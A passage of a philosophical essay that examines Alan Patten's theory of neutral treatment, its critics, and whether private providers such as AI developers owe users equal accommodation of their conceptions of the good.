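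They may also be worse off because the policy succeeds with other people. Suppose a state taxes bingo halls to encourage people to join reading groups, and half the players switch. Some halls close, so the remaining players travel further and pay more for a duller evening. On the state's own view, these people already had the worst way of life, and the policy has made it harder to follow without giving them anything in return.

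This argument is effective partly because it does not assume that bingo is as good as reading. But it makes the degree of unfairness depend on how many people fail to respond and how much they lose. Patten accepts this. People have an interest in holding a worthwhile conception of the good as well as in fulfilling the one they have, and a perfectionist policy might sometimes advance the first without much damage to the second. He would allow a modest subsidy that saved opera from vanishing, although he sees some unfairness in it. He thinks even a subsidy paid for by a windfall might be somewhat unfair.

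Some perfectionists deny that the unconverted get nothing. Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires an adequate range of valuable options, so everybody gains when the state keeps that range open. Patten agrees that this avoids his fairness objection but doubts that it justifies much, because complex liberal societies already contain thousands of options. Raz himself later observed that nearly every society has enough options, but that many societies stop foreigners, poor people and other groups from taking them up. The remedy is to end this exclusion, which does not require the state to favour any way of life.

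*Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect* defends public arts funding with a different argument that everyone gains. It holds that outstanding achievements help give every citizen good reason for a strong sense of self-respect. The state would not be trying to improve anyone's taste, so it would not matter that some people never visit a gallery. If this is right, everyone who pays also benefits. But the argument depends on the controversial premise that a stranger's success in an art I care nothing about can strengthen my own grounds for self-respect.

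Lister's perfectionist, who thinks that justice includes a fair opportunity for meaningful work, is harder to answer because he is not trying to convert anyone. Lister says that Patten attacks the weakest kind of perfectionism, which would sacrifice people's rights to maximise excellence. A more plausible perfectionist respects rights for their own sake but uses the truth about human flourishing to work out which rights people have. Under this view, if someone pursues wealth instead of meaningful work, the state does not pressure them to change or compensate them for choosing badly. Lister suspects that Patten cannot exclude this view unless he also requires the state to justify its principles of justice in terms that people with different conceptions of the good can accept.

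Patten says he needs no such requirement, because his complaint on behalf of people who prefer leisure holds whatever reasons the state gives. His point about well-being supports him, since opportunities for absorbing work do little for someone who does not want them. A perfectionist can still reply that people are entitled to what is good for them rather than to what they happen to value. Patten has a reasonable case against that view, but it depends on a claim about what justice requires, which she can reject without contradicting herself.

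### Fair shares or equal success

Patten considers an objection to his own view, that if it is good for people to live by their own values, the state might owe them success and not just a fair chance of it. He compares a state that offers only a fair chance to an onlooker who lets a bully attack someone weaker and calls it impartiality. A state that gives equal help to a popular way of life and a struggling one may also be siding with the stronger.

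Patten answers with the example of the town that opens its field to every team sport. On the equal-success view, the town would be taking sides unless it made cricket as successful as softball, either by helping cricket or by holding softball back. He expects most people to find this absurd. Requiring equal success would also conflict with his view, illustrated by Harold's champagne, that people with a fair share are responsible for their own tastes.

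Patten does not think this settles the matter. The disagreement is part of a larger one between resourcists, who think justice concerns fair shares of resources, and welfarists, who think it concerns how well people fare with what they have. He concludes that neutrality of treatment belongs to resourcism and "stands or falls" with it. If resourcism is correct, neutral treatment follows naturally. But someone who thinks the state should compensate people for unchosen disadvantages, as Lippert-Rasmussen does, may want it to give some conceptions of the good more than an equal share.

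Much of the argument still holds after this concession. A welfarist can also object to the lacrosse tax, because it makes enthusiasts less able to live as they want without doing the same to anyone else. The stronger claim that equal help is enough requires resourcism. But welfarists and resourcists can agree that a state should not help one group more than another when the difference has nothing to do with need or justice.

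### The Tuesday Worshippers

In *Equality, Responsibility, and Culture*, Quong (2015) argues that some of Patten's conclusions do not follow even from resourcism. He takes an example from Patten's book. In a society where everyone worships on Sunday or not at all, schools and government offices close on Saturdays and Sundays. Some citizens then freely convert to a new religion whose members worship on Tuesday, and they ask for Tuesdays and Sundays off instead. Patten thinks justice gives the state a reason to accommodate them.

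The Tuesday Worshippers want no more days off than anyone else, but Quong points out that changing the timetable would burden people who have arranged their jobs and leisure around Saturdays. The converts chose a religion that was hard to practise under the existing timetable. A resourcist would not pay for someone's mansion, so it is unclear why the converts should not also bear the burden of their choice.

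Patten thinks the state can dismiss a religion as an expensive taste only if it has first treated that religion neutrally. If a state made Christianity its official religion and Muslims complained, nobody would tell them they had expensive tastes. Quong thinks this case differs from that of the converts, because the Muslims were treated unfairly all along. The choice of Saturday and Sunday disadvantaged nobody when it was made, so the converts changed their minds under fair conditions.

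Patten and Quong both appeal to Dworkin's auction, in which castaways use equal numbers of clamshells to bid for an island's resources. Dworkin thought it would be unfair to turn everything on the island into equal bundles of claret and plovers' eggs, because the auction should offer goods in forms that suit people's different plans. Patten infers that a fair distribution has to respond to what people value. Quong accepts this for what people value at the time of the auction, but not for values they adopt later. In his example, Albert buys land for an apple farm and then has a religious revelation that requires him to build a place of worship at the foot of a mountain. Betty owns that land and has turned it into a lucrative vineyard, so Albert can no longer afford it. He would have outbid her if he had converted before the auction, but Quong thinks he still has no right to make everyone hold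 it again.

Patten replies that fairness matters when people make a claim, not only when they form their beliefs. Suppose a neutral state made Christianity official after its Muslim citizens had formed their faith. They would obviously have grounds for complaint, even though they formed their commitments under fair conditions. Patten also distinguishes restarting the auction from letting people trade after it. Albert cannot cancel everyone's purchases, but if he could afford Betty's land, he would have a complaint against a law that stopped him from buying it. Similarly, the Tuesday Worshippers want the public timetable to respond to changes in people's plans as markets do, and only in proportion to their numbers.

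Patten is more convincing about timing than about markets. Betty gets Albert's money when he buys her land, but people who had planned around Saturday get nothing when the state moves the day off. Quong makes the related point that official holidays are a shared public resource, not something each person owns and can trade. The disruption to people's plans is a reason to phase in a change or accommodate the converts in some other way, but it doesn't show that the converts have no claim. Quong believes they have one and denies only that Dworkin's theory supports it. He suspects that in such cases it usually doesn't matter whether people chose to join a minority. He and Patten therefore agree that people who freely convert keep their claim to fair treatment.

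### Sports-haters, atheists and the cost of evening things out

In *Against hands-on neutrality*, De Vries (2020) objects on behalf of people who have no stake in the goods being shared out. Suppose a town builds football fields and then, to be fair, adds tennis and basketball courts. People who dislike all sport have to help pay for everything. Or suppose a traditionally Christian country subsidises employers who give Muslims time off on Friday afternoons. Atheists who do not care which day is the day of rest have to help pay for the subsidy.

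De Vries accepts that the state may sometimes tax people for things they don't use. If football fields are a good way to reduce obesity, the sports-haters should pay their share. But De Vries objects to taxing them simply to make things equal between football fans and tennis fans, because this creates a new inequality between people who care about sport and people who don't. The sports-haters have an equal claim to live their own lives, and a birdwatcher among them might have spent the money on binoculars.

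The objection has force because it uses Patten's own argument against him. The taxpayer who didn't care about lacrosse had a complaint about the lacrosse facility, and charging her for squash courts as well would not resolve that complaint.

The town could try to compensate everybody, including the birdwatchers. De Vries works out what this might cost in a town of 25,000 people that builds a skateboard park for $360,000. If 1,000 residents skateboard, the town has spent $360 on each of them. Spending the same amount on each of another 14,000 residents who play other sports would cost $5.04 million, and including 9,000 people whose aims have nothing to do with sport would add $3.24 million. The total would be $8.28 million, or 23 times the price of the park. Compensating only the groups the town can afford to compensate would be unfair to the others.

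Patten's theory partly answers this objection. Privatization, which he considers the purest form of neutrality, would leave people to pay for their own sports. The $8.28 million shows how heavily the town has favoured 1,000 skateboarders, and the cheapest way to restore neutrality is to charge them for the park. This would also satisfy the sports-haters. Privatization does not work for language, because a state cannot leave the language of its courts to private purchase. But the objection is also weaker there, because a majority speaker with no interest in languages still benefits from schools and courts in a language she understands, while a sports-hater does not benefit from a football field.

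De Vries also argues that, given this baseline, Patten's principle applies to few cases. Patten says that the state owes no compensation for policies that justice requires. But sports facilities promote health, and public services have to use a language that many people speak, so most of his examples might fall outside the principle. Patten can answer that health requires some kind of sports facility, but not a skateboard park in particular, and that neutrality governs the choice of which kind to build.

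De Vries recommends a weighted lottery for choosing between equally good policies. If a state can afford only an art museum or an opera house to attract tourists, and three million citizens prefer art while one million prefer opera, the museum would get a 75 percent chance. This seems fair when the state can do only one of two things, but a state that can afford schools in two languages doesn't need a lottery.

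Finally, De Vries tries to explain why neutral treatment sometimes seems right. Suppose a prison hires Christian chaplains but no imams or rabbis. On De Vries's account, this is unfair because the prison aims to give spiritual support to a religiously mixed population, and Christian chaplains alone can't do that. But suppose instead that the prison hires chaplains only to keep order, and only the Christian prisoners are disorderly. Christian chaplains would then be enough to achieve the prison's aim, yet a Muslim prisoner who wanted an imam would have the same complaint as before. Patten's principle explains that complaint better, because it is about what each prisoner gets, not what the prison was trying to achieve.

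### Unfairness without a lost opportunity

Cordelli defends neutrality of justification and tests Patten's theory with four cases. Two were discussed earlier: Divine Egalitarianism, in which the state treats everyone equally for theological reasons, and Humanitarian Policy, in which the state sends aid through a religious organisation. Patten also replies to Divine Egalitarianism by pointing out that supporters of neutrality of justification usually ask what reason a charitable observer would give for a law, rather than what moved the legislators. A charitable observer would say that these laws treat people as equals, so they might be acceptable under Cordelli's own theory too.

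Her other two cases are stronger objections to Patten's argument, because in both the state seems to do something wrong although nobody loses a fair opportunity. In Self-Effacing Costs, a perfectionist policy places no burden on third parties, so Patten's objection to perfectionism, which depends on such burdens, does not apply. Patten concedes that his grounds for neutrality cannot explain what is wrong with such a policy, and suggests that a separate principle against paternalism might. He adds that he had only claimed that perfectionism is generally unfair, assuming that real policies leave some people worse off.

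In Symbolic Establishment, the state favours one religion or culture symbolically without affecting anybody's opportunities. It might name one faith in its constitution but give that faith no money or legal privileges. Citizens of other faiths could live as they did before, so a theory based on fair opportunity seems to give no reason to object.

While writing his book, Patten thought of such cases as similar to a tax. Anyone who followed a disfavoured religion would have to put up with an official message that she did not fully belong, and this would reduce her opportunities much as a lacrosse tax reduces an enthusiast's. Cordelli's example and others like it persuaded him that this account was not enough. In 2017 he said that he was inclined to extend it, so that neutrality of treatment rests on fair opportunity for self-determination and also on other values related to fairness, including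 "something like fair access to the state's symbolic resources". He concluded that neutrality of treatment needs a fuller account of its moral basis, not that he should adopt neutrality of justification.

This is a bigger change than the short passage suggests. In his 2012 article, Patten said that a disparaging message makes it worse to deny same-sex couples the right to marry, which is already a loss of opportunity. He now accepts that favouring one group symbolically can be unfair even when nobody has lost an opportunity.

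Patten does not say what counts as a symbolic resource, or whether fair access to one means honouring every group or none. He also describes the new value as fair access to the state's symbolic resources, so a person can claim it only against a state. Fair opportunity for self-determination, by contrast, concerns her chances of living as she wants, which other organisations might also be able to damage.

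## Three views on who owes neutral treatment

Suppose a private company that owns a sports ground charges lacrosse players 25 percent more than anyone else. They cost the company nothing extra, but it charges more because they will pay. If a town council did this, Patten would say that it had denied the players a fair opportunity for self-determination. Whether the company has wronged them depends on who owes people that opportunity.

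There are three plausible views on who owes neutral treatment. The first is that only the state does. The second is that anyone who provides a shared resource does, where a shared resource is something that one party controls and many people use to pursue different conceptions of the good. The third is that a provider owes it only when people depend on what it provides. Patten argues at length that the state has the duty but says almost nothing about who else might. Anyone defending one of these views therefore has to build much of the case from other sources, mostly writing on discrimination.

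### Only the state

Patten directly addresses who owes neutral treatment only in a footnote about George Sher, a critic of neutrality. Sher moves from the modest claim that no kind of reason is off limits in politics to the bolder claim that governments may promote the good as legitimately as private individuals may. Patten accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because governments have a general reason of fairness to be neutral that "does not apply in the same way to individuals".

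The footnote does not explain the difference, but a premise of his 2014 book probably does. As Quong summarises it, the book's argument for neutrality starts from the ideas that the state must treat its citizens equally and that everyone has an important interest in self-determination. Equal treatment here means being equally responsive to all citizens' interests and not favouring any group. If both ideas are true, the state cannot spend public money on your way of life and ignore mine.

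People have an interest in self-determination whoever they are dealing with. But hardly anyone believes that private people must be equally responsive to everyone's interests. A father can pay for his own daughter's violin lessons without paying for every other child's on the street. If he has no duty of equal responsiveness, Patten's argument does not require him to pay for theirs.

The state also lacks a private person's excuse for partiality. The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau, in *The Duty to Treat Others as Equals*, observes that a state has no interests apart from those of its members, so nobody thinks it has a personal interest in being left alone. A baker also serves the public, but he opened his shop to advance his own interests and still tries to live by his own beliefs while he works there.

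Fair opportunity is also meant partly to let private individuals favour their own conceptions of the good. A Methodist with a fair share of resources will probably spend some of them on her chapel and on Methodist books and charities. If she had to help Islam and atheism as much as Methodism, she could hardly pursue her own conception of the good. People can also pursue their convictions through business. Someone may open a Christian bookshop to spread her faith, and customers may shop there to support it. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, whom Moreau cites, argues that people realise many of their personal goals through their work and therefore have a strong interest in choosing whom to deal with, even in commercial life.

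Patten himself says that people may show some partiality to their own projects and attachments. He uses this to explain why the citizens of a country that receives immigrants may give their own cultures some priority when the state cannot recognise every culture. If partiality is sometimes permissible even for citizens acting through a state, it would be odd to forbid it to a bookseller.

Patten's view of markets supports the same conclusion. In a passage of his book that Quong quotes, he says that only privatization, which lets people spend their own resources as they like, achieves neutral treatment perfectly. Yet the sellers in a market are rarely neutral. A street with a halal butcher, a vegan café and a pork-pie shop accommodates everyone equally, in Patten's sense, as long as the same rules apply to all three. By the same reasoning, a state can let one company sell a Catholic AI assistant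 and another sell an atheist one without departing from neutrality, and the doubting Catholic who is advised to pray can try a competitor's assistant.

This is a good argument, but it relies on an idealised market. Patten assumes that people start with fair shares of resources, and he concedes that market failures and historical injustices can justify departing from privatization. His model of a fair market is Dworkin's auction, which also rules out needless limits on how buyers may use the goods. Quong describes an unfair version in which clay is for sale but making satirical sculptures from it is illegal. People who wanted the clay for satire would not bid, so the price would not reflect what they lose by going without it.

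Once someone has bought the clay, however, she can make whatever pots she likes, and a customer who wanted a satirical sculpture has no grounds for complaint. If the state alone owes neutral treatment, an AI developer is like the potter. But if most people used one company's model to write, study and seek advice, that company would look more like the auctioneer, because it would decide the form in which everyone else received the clay.

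The market argument also depends on customers being able to see what they are buying. Regular customers of a vegan café know that it serves no meat, but the doubting Catholic did not choose his assistant for its attitude to leaving the Church, and he may never find out that it has one. When a product's leanings are hidden, its sales are weak evidence of whether customers want them.

One can accept all this and still say that the state should put it right. It could make companies disclose their products' leanings, break up monopolies, fund a public alternative or require neutrality by law. On this account, the developer would have no duty to be neutral until the state imposed one. The legal philosopher John Gardner took a similar position on discrimination in a 2018 paper that Moreau discusses. He argued that a government may forbid employers and shops to discriminate because this serves a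 social goal, or because a large employer can bear certain costs more easily than a disadvantaged person can. In his view, employers and shops have no such moral duty before the law is passed, and a government that decides against passing it makes no mistake.

Moreau replies that most people hold a stronger view, that discrimination is wrong in itself and the law recognises a duty employers and shopkeepers already had. A landlord who turns away Muslims seems to wrong them even in a country where no law forbids it. That case is awkward for anyone who wants to put every duty of fairness on the state.

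A defender of the state-only view can answer that discrimination is a separate wrong. The landlord may not turn Muslims away, but it does not follow that he must accommodate Islam as much as Christianity. That answer is reasonable, so a better test is a case of unequal accommodation without exclusion, such as the sports company, which lets lacrosse players in but charges them more. Most people would probably not mind this if there were another ground across the road, but the players' complaint would sound much more serious if the company owned the only ground within fifty miles, even though it had done exactly the same thing. The state-only view has trouble explaining why the lack of another ground should change what the company owes them.

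### Anyone who provides a shared resource

If every provider of a shared resource owes neutral treatment, the company wrongs the lacrosse players whether or not there is another ground nearby. The argument for this has four steps:

1. People have an important interest in being able to pursue the conception of the good that they hold.
2. A provider that accommodates some conceptions of the good more than others leaves some people less able to pursue theirs.
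3. Anyone who can affect people's opportunities in this way owes them a fair opportunity.
4. A provider therefore has a pro tanto reason to accommodate conceptions of the good equally.

The first step is Patten's own, and the second is hard to deny. A lacrosse player who pays a 25 percent surcharge loses the same amount whether a council or a company collects it. Either way, it does the same harm to her well-being and autonomy, which are Patten's two general reasons for caring about self-determination.

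Some of what Patten writes seems to support the third step. In his 2017 reply, he says that "the pro tanto claim we have on others" is for a fair opportunity. He says "others", not "the state". But he was correcting a critic about what people can claim, not whom they can claim it from, so the wording is weak evidence. His philanthropist is also a private person, but neither he nor Lister says that she would wrong one of the projects by giving it less. The example suggests that private people can be neutral in Patten's sense, but it doesn't show that they have to be.

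The third step is false as it stands. In Patten's example of the public field, the would-be cricketers cannot get a game because nearly all their neighbours prefer softball. The neighbours affect the cricketers' opportunities more than the council does, and they could solve the problem by taking up cricket, but nobody thinks they owe the cricketers this. According to Quong, a basic commitment of Dworkin's theory is that other people's preferences are part of the background against which we work out what is fair, so a person has no complaint of injustice when those preferences make his plans more expensive.

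Limiting the third step to people who control something that others need helps only a little. Betty controls the land on which Albert wants to build his place of worship, but Quong and Patten agree that she need not sell it at a price he can afford. Being able to affect someone's fair opportunity is therefore not enough to create a duty to provide it, and the argument needs some further basis for that duty.

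Moreau offers the best hope of doing so, because she argues that private people owe one another equality too, even at home. Her main reason is that everyone's life matters equally, so nobody should treat another person as an inferior. Private people can treat others as inferiors, just as the state can. Their choices about friends, children and good causes help determine which groups have power and which get deference. People also make these choices as parents, hosts or members of a religion, and social expectations shape all these roles. Moreau thinks most of us already accept duties of this kind. Parents do something wrong if they send their son to an expensive private school while insisting that the overcrowded public one is good enough for their daughter. A host also does something wrong by planning a dinner of omelettes without asking whether any guest is allergic to eggs.

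A duty to give everyone's interests equal weight would be impossible to live with, and Moreau does not propose one. She says that people fail to treat someone as an equal when they do any of the following:

- They subordinate her to others, by marking her out as inferior, by ignoring her needs or by adding to the low standing of a group to which she belongs.
- They infringe her right to a particular "deliberative freedom", which is the freedom to make a choice without having to think about a trait such as her gender, or about what other people assume about it.
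- They deny her a "basic good" that they could give her, meaning something she needs if she is to be a full and equal member of society and be seen as one.

Moreau adds that how much a private person must do depends on that person's other obligations and projects, as with the duty to help people in need. She thinks it is easier to say what businesses must do, because there are definite steps every employer or shop can take.

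If Moreau is right, a company can owe people equality without being a state and before any law requires it. That fills part of the gap, but the company owes much less than neutral treatment. The lacrosse surcharge passes all three of Moreau's tests, although it is one of Patten's central examples of unfairness. It does not mark anyone out as inferior, the players have no obvious right to book a pitch without having to think about their choice of sport, and lacrosse is not a basic good. Moreau writes about discrimination on grounds such as race and religion, whereas a conception of the good can also include a hobby.

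Her tests apply more readily to religion. Someone who wants life insurance can plausibly claim the freedom to buy it without having to think about what others assume about her religion, and religious financial advice like that described earlier might infringe that freedom. The doubting Catholic cannot make that claim, because he raised the subject himself, but he might object that the reply marked atheists as inferior by treating atheism as a lapse for a priest to correct.

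A single reply from an AI assistant is unlikely to lower anyone's standing. But Moreau also considers choices that do harm only in bulk, such as whom to date or invite to a party, which together can keep a whole group in a lower social position. Thousands of people each contribute a tiny part of that harm, so it is hard to say what any one of them must do. A single AI company can produce thousands of similar replies and could change them all, so Moreau's argument may apply more clearly to a developer than to the private individuals she has in mind.

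Even so, the developer could meet Moreau's standard without being neutral. It could make sure its model never disparages atheists but still let it give warmer and more detailed help to people who want to become Catholics.

Gardner's *Private Activities and Personal Autonomy*, which predates the essay Moreau criticises, suggests a different way to fill the gap. Gardner defends laws that forbid race and gender discrimination by employers, landlords, schools and shops. In his view, the state may prohibit only what destroys personal autonomy and may require only what enhances it. People cannot lead autonomous lives without access to a reasonable range of jobs, goods and services. They also need to take pride in who they are, which is difficult if the law lets others keep them off a bus or a beach. Gardner thinks these two needs are enough to justify imposing duties on private businesses.

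This argument is compatible with Patten's, since he treats self-determination as one part of autonomy. But Gardner's reasons require a reasonable range of options, and a person can have that without equal help. Catholics and atheists may both have plenty of good books, advisers and communities to choose from even if one assistant favours the Catholics. Patten used a similar point against Raz's case for perfectionism. A defender of private neutrality cannot easily say that options are scarce enough to justify duties on companies but too plentiful to justify perfectionist state policies.

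Gardner also gives a reason to keep duties of this kind out of some parts of life. He calls a relationship or activity "direction-sensitive" if outside control would damage it. A priest can move to a new parish on his bishop's orders and still be a good priest there. But if officials chose everyone's spouse, marriage would become a different institution, because spontaneous choice is now part of it. A society that regulated every direction-sensitive relationship would leave its members with fewer kinds of life to choose from, and so with less autonomy.

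Requiring every provider to be neutral would do similar damage. A Christian bookshop, a Jewish newspaper and a humanist summer camp each serve many people, some of whom don't share the owners' conception of the good. If these providers had to accommodate every conception equally, they could not fulfil their purpose, and the people who value them would lose part of their opportunity for self-determination.

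If every provider owes neutral treatment, a Christian bookshop does something slightly unfair, and needs an excuse, whenever it leaves atheist books off its shelves. This is so even if the duty is only pro tanto, so that the bookseller's own aims can outweigh it. When Patten discussed a racist who wanted all-white public services, he denied that the man had any claim to outweigh. An atheist who wants equal shelf space in a Christian bookshop is nothing like a racist, but he doesn't seem to have a claim either. The view that every provider owes neutral treatment is therefore probably the least plausible of the three.

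### Only providers on whom people depend

The Christian bookshop would be in a different position if it were the only source of books in the country and had invited everyone to rely on it. This suggests that providers owe neutral treatment only in special circumstances. Three conditions seem important:

- The resource matters for pursuing one's aims. An assistant that people consult about faith or marriage meets this condition more easily than one that suggests film titles.
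- Leaving is costly. Alternatives may be absent, expensive or much worse, or people may lose a great deal by switching.
- The provider presents itself as serving everyone. It offers a general service, without telling people that it has a religious or political mission.

Each condition addresses a difficulty with the other views. If the resource matters, people have more at stake than a minor preference. If leaving is hard, the market argument is weaker, because one provider's partiality no longer offsets another's. A provider that presents itself as serving everyone cannot easily defend its partiality as the pursuit of its own ideals, since it never told anyone it had them. It has also given people reason to expect that it will serve them as well as it serves others.

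The law has long treated some businesses in roughly this way. English common law required an innkeeper with room to take in any traveller who could pay, and a traveller who arrived at nightfall might have found no other inn for miles. Today, electricity and water companies usually have to supply every household in their area on published terms, and a household cannot connect itself to a rival set of water pipes. The common law also required common carriers, which offered to transport goods or passengers for anybody, to accept all customers at a reasonable charge. This duty, however, depended mainly on what the carrier had offered to the public, so a carrier that worked only for selected clients did not have it.

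The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan defends a related view of discrimination. As Moreau reports it, he holds that some private roles have a "sufficiently public character" to weaken a person's claim to be left alone. Employers have this character because of their power over people, and sellers of goods and services because they offer to serve the public. Khaitan's separate reason for imposing duties on them is that they can help end the disadvantages of certain groups. He is writing about discrimination, so extending his view to neutral treatment is a further step.

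Moreau objects to both parts. She points out that she has at least as much power over her small daughter as any employer has over his staff, but nobody concludes that parents have a weaker claim to freedom. She also questions whether sellers offer to serve everyone. Her example is Jack Phillips, a baker in Colorado who refused on religious grounds to make a wedding cake for a gay couple, Charlie Craig and David Mullins. Phillips said he had only ever offered to sell wedding cakes to couples whose marriages his religion accepted. The reply that he had implicitly agreed to serve everybody assumes what he disputed.

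The example of the daughter weakens the dependence view less than Moreau implies. Parents keep much of their freedom, but Moreau herself thinks they must treat their children as equals, and children depend on their parents more than anyone depends on a company. So power over people who cannot easily leave may create a duty to treat them fairly, even if it does not reduce anyone's liberty in general.

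Phillips is a harder case because his example shows that a business that looks general-purpose may have real convictions behind it. This difficulty is smaller for a company that advertises a general-purpose product to the whole public and declares no religious mission. Moreau also gives a reason to worry less about the freedom of large companies. She says their owners mainly want to make a profit, and the law can regulate how they treat customers without destroying what people value in a commercial relationship. She contrasts them with small businesses that express an ideal, such as a shop that exists to promote the art of the Haida, an Indigenous people of the Pacific Northwest. She uses this contrast to decide where the law should step in, though she thinks the moral duty applies to everyone. But the contrast is also relevant to how much a company would lose by being neutral, and a large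 company would usually lose less than the Haida shop.

Gardner discusses two British cases that show another weakness in relying on how a provider presents itself. In 1973, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a Conservative club that refused to admit black people. The law forbade discrimination in services to "the public or a section of the public", and the judges decided that it did not cover the club because the members personally selected whom to admit. A year later, the court considered a couple who fostered children for a local authority. Far-right activists had urged them to turn black children away. The couple never did, but the judges held that doing so would have been unlawful because the couple accepted every child the authority sent.

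Gardner thought this way of drawing the line was close to circular, because the more consistently a club chose members on the basis of prejudice, the more private it looked and the freer it was to go on doing so. In 1976 Parliament extended the law to clubs with 25 or more members and exempted people who took children into their homes as part of the family. Whether the law applied then depended on the kind of relationship rather than on how selective the people in it had been.

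An AI developer could use the same loophole by announcing that its assistant has a Catholic outlook, and in many circumstances this would be a good answer to a complaint about neutrality. Although a club that announces its racism still wrongs the people it excludes, a newspaper that announces its religion gives readers a fair chance to buy a different paper. The answer is weaker when people have no alternative. A water company, for example, could not escape its duties by declaring itself Methodist. The third condition therefore seems to matter most when leaving is moderately difficult, and hardly at all when it is impossible.

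The inns, railways and water companies also leave a larger problem, because a duty to serve everyone need not be a duty to accommodate everyone's conception of the good equally. An innkeeper had to give a Jewish traveller a bed but did not have to cook him a kosher supper. Electricity companies come closer to neutral treatment, but only because electricity is what Patten calls a generic benefit, equally useful in a church and a casino. Advice about whether to leave the Church is not generic. Because the assistant replied to the doubting Catholic, its developer has already done what the law required of an innkeeper, even if the assistant gives some people much better help than others.

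Broadcasting is a closer precedent. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and to give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1969, partly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. Scarcity thus helped justify a duty about the content of a service, not just access to it. But the duty concerned public controversies and did not require equal time. It also came from a government regulator that licensed the stations, so someone who thinks that only the state owes neutrality could accept it as one way the state fulfils its own duty.

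The dependence view therefore needs a separate argument for equal help, because the old duties to serve the public do not supply one. A person who depends on a provider can surely expect a decent service and honest information, but it is less obvious why she can expect as much help as everybody else. The best answer starts from what the provider has already undertaken. The teacher of a voluntary evening class owes strangers nothing, but once she has invited everyone to enrol and they have given up their evenings, she owes something to all of them on the same footing. She can spend longer with a student who is struggling, since that reason is connected with teaching, but not with a student who shares her religion for that reason alone. A provider that has made the same offer to everyone, and on whom they all now rely, seems to need a similar kind of reason for helping some of them less.

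This argument is a construction, and it is stronger for some conceptions of the good than for others. The teacher's Catholic students can complain if she neglects them for being Catholics, but it is less clear that they can if her examples happen to come from Protestant history, although that also accommodates them less. A provider's duty may therefore be firm when two people ask for the same kind of help and get unequal answers, as the two converts did, and weaker when a general design suits some people better.

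It also follows that a company can acquire the duty by growing and lose it when a competitor arrives. What people owe us often changes with how much we depend on them, so this is less strange for a moral duty than it may seem. If the sports company owns the only ground for miles and has a sign at the gate welcoming every sport, the lacrosse players have a reasonable complaint about the surcharge. If a second ground opens across the road at the normal price, they can play there instead.

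## Whether the fairness argument needs coercion or common ownership

Patten's argument does not need coercion. But without it, most of his examples depend on public ownership, because the land, money or symbols belong to all citizens and the state lets some citizens have more than their share. An AI company is privately owned, so this kind of fairness argument does not apply to it unless the public also has some claim on its model.

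### Taking the force out

Coercion is plainly part of what is wrong with the lacrosse facility. Patten describes the scheme as some people using "the coercive power of the state" to make others subsidise their sport. If the enthusiasts had bought the land and raised the money themselves, nobody else would have a complaint. But in that case the town would neither force anyone to pay nor favour lacrosse, so a better test would remove the coercion and keep the favouritism.

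To alter the lacrosse tax in this way, suppose the town owns a sports ground that anyone may hire, and charges lacrosse teams 25 percent more than other teams because they will pay it. Nobody has to hire the ground, yet the surcharge seems as unfair as the tax did. The public field example gives the same result. The authority already owns the land, so opening it costs taxpayers almost nothing. If it admitted softball players but not cricketers, it would treat the cricketers unfairly without taking any money from them.

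The authority can call the police if the cricketers set up their stumps, but so can a private landowner. If relying on trespass law counts as coercion, almost every owner coerces everyone else, and coercion cannot explain why a town has a duty of neutrality that a farmer with a spare field lacks.

Taxes are a more serious kind of force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts an arts subsidy as noncoercive, but *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* calls the use of tax money an indirect form of coercion and argues that citizens' welfare justifies it. A subsidy funded without taxes would avoid this dispute.

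### The opera windfall

Patten reports a case from Richard Arneson, a critic of neutrality, in which a state receives a windfall and uses it to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. According to Arneson (2003), in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, supporters of neutrality see it as the ideal of religious tolerance extended to every dispute about how to live. Tolerance mostly forbids persecution and pressure, and the opera subsidy involves neither. Patten objected to perfectionist policies because the people they fail to convert pay for them without benefiting, but in this case those people seem to pay nothing.

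Patten answers in a footnote that opera's nearest rivals may still lose. If the subsidy draws some fans of musicals to opera, musicals may become more expensive or worse, which burdens the devoted fans who stay. As an invented example, suppose a musical costs $500,000 to stage and 10,000 people share the cost at $50 each. If 3,000 of them switch to opera, the remaining 7,000 have to pay about $71 each or accept a smaller orchestra.

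The loss is real, but the answer would also apply to cases that aren't unfair. A private opera company with a brilliant new director could attract the same 3,000 people, and the fans of musicals would pay the same $71. Nobody thinks the company would have wronged them. Patten himself denies that would-be cricketers have a complaint just because most of their neighbours prefer softball. So the subsidy cannot be unfair merely because it raises the cost of someone's favourite pursuit.

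Patten could say that the private company charges its audience what opera costs, whereas the state helps opera undercut its rivals. But a rich opera lover might pay half the price of every ticket, and her gift would hurt musicals as much as the state's subsidy does. She gives up her own money, though, while the state gives up money it could have spent on a swimming pool, on musicals as well as opera, or on a tax cut. The subsidy costs taxpayers nothing only if the alternative is to throw the windfall away. If the windfall is $10 million and there are a million citizens, each has some claim to $10, and those who dislike opera get nothing for their share.

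This reply is better than the one about musicals because it works even if nobody switches, and it does not imply that successful private producers act unfairly. But it makes the unfairness depend on who owns the money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection to perfectionism without coercion, from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. He argued that when the state changes the incentives attached to people's options, it can manipulate people and insult them by treating them as unable to make their own moral decisions. This may count against a state that uses incentives to draw people to the opera for their own good. But it does not explain the complaint of someone who never goes, and a state that supported opera for the sake of artistic excellence would not be judging anyone's ability to choose.

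### Holding things for other people

Officials control public land and public money on behalf of all the citizens. The same is arguably true of the state's symbols, and Patten later suggested that people are owed something like fair access to them. Legislators write a constitution in the name of the whole people, so if it honours only one religion, citizens of other faiths have a reason to object. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that when a government denigrates the doctrines people live by, it suggests that those people are worth less than other citizens. A newspaper columnist who denigrates a religion does not speak on behalf of its members.

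The philanthropist with two worthy projects spends her own money, and Patten uses her only to show how one might measure equal help. If she instead managed a fund that somebody else had left to both projects, she would wrong one by favouring the other without a reason connected to the fund's purpose. Trust law likewise generally requires trustees to be impartial between beneficiaries. The philanthropist would still be a private person who forces nobody to do anything, so a duty of equal treatment can exist without a state if someone holds what belongs to others.

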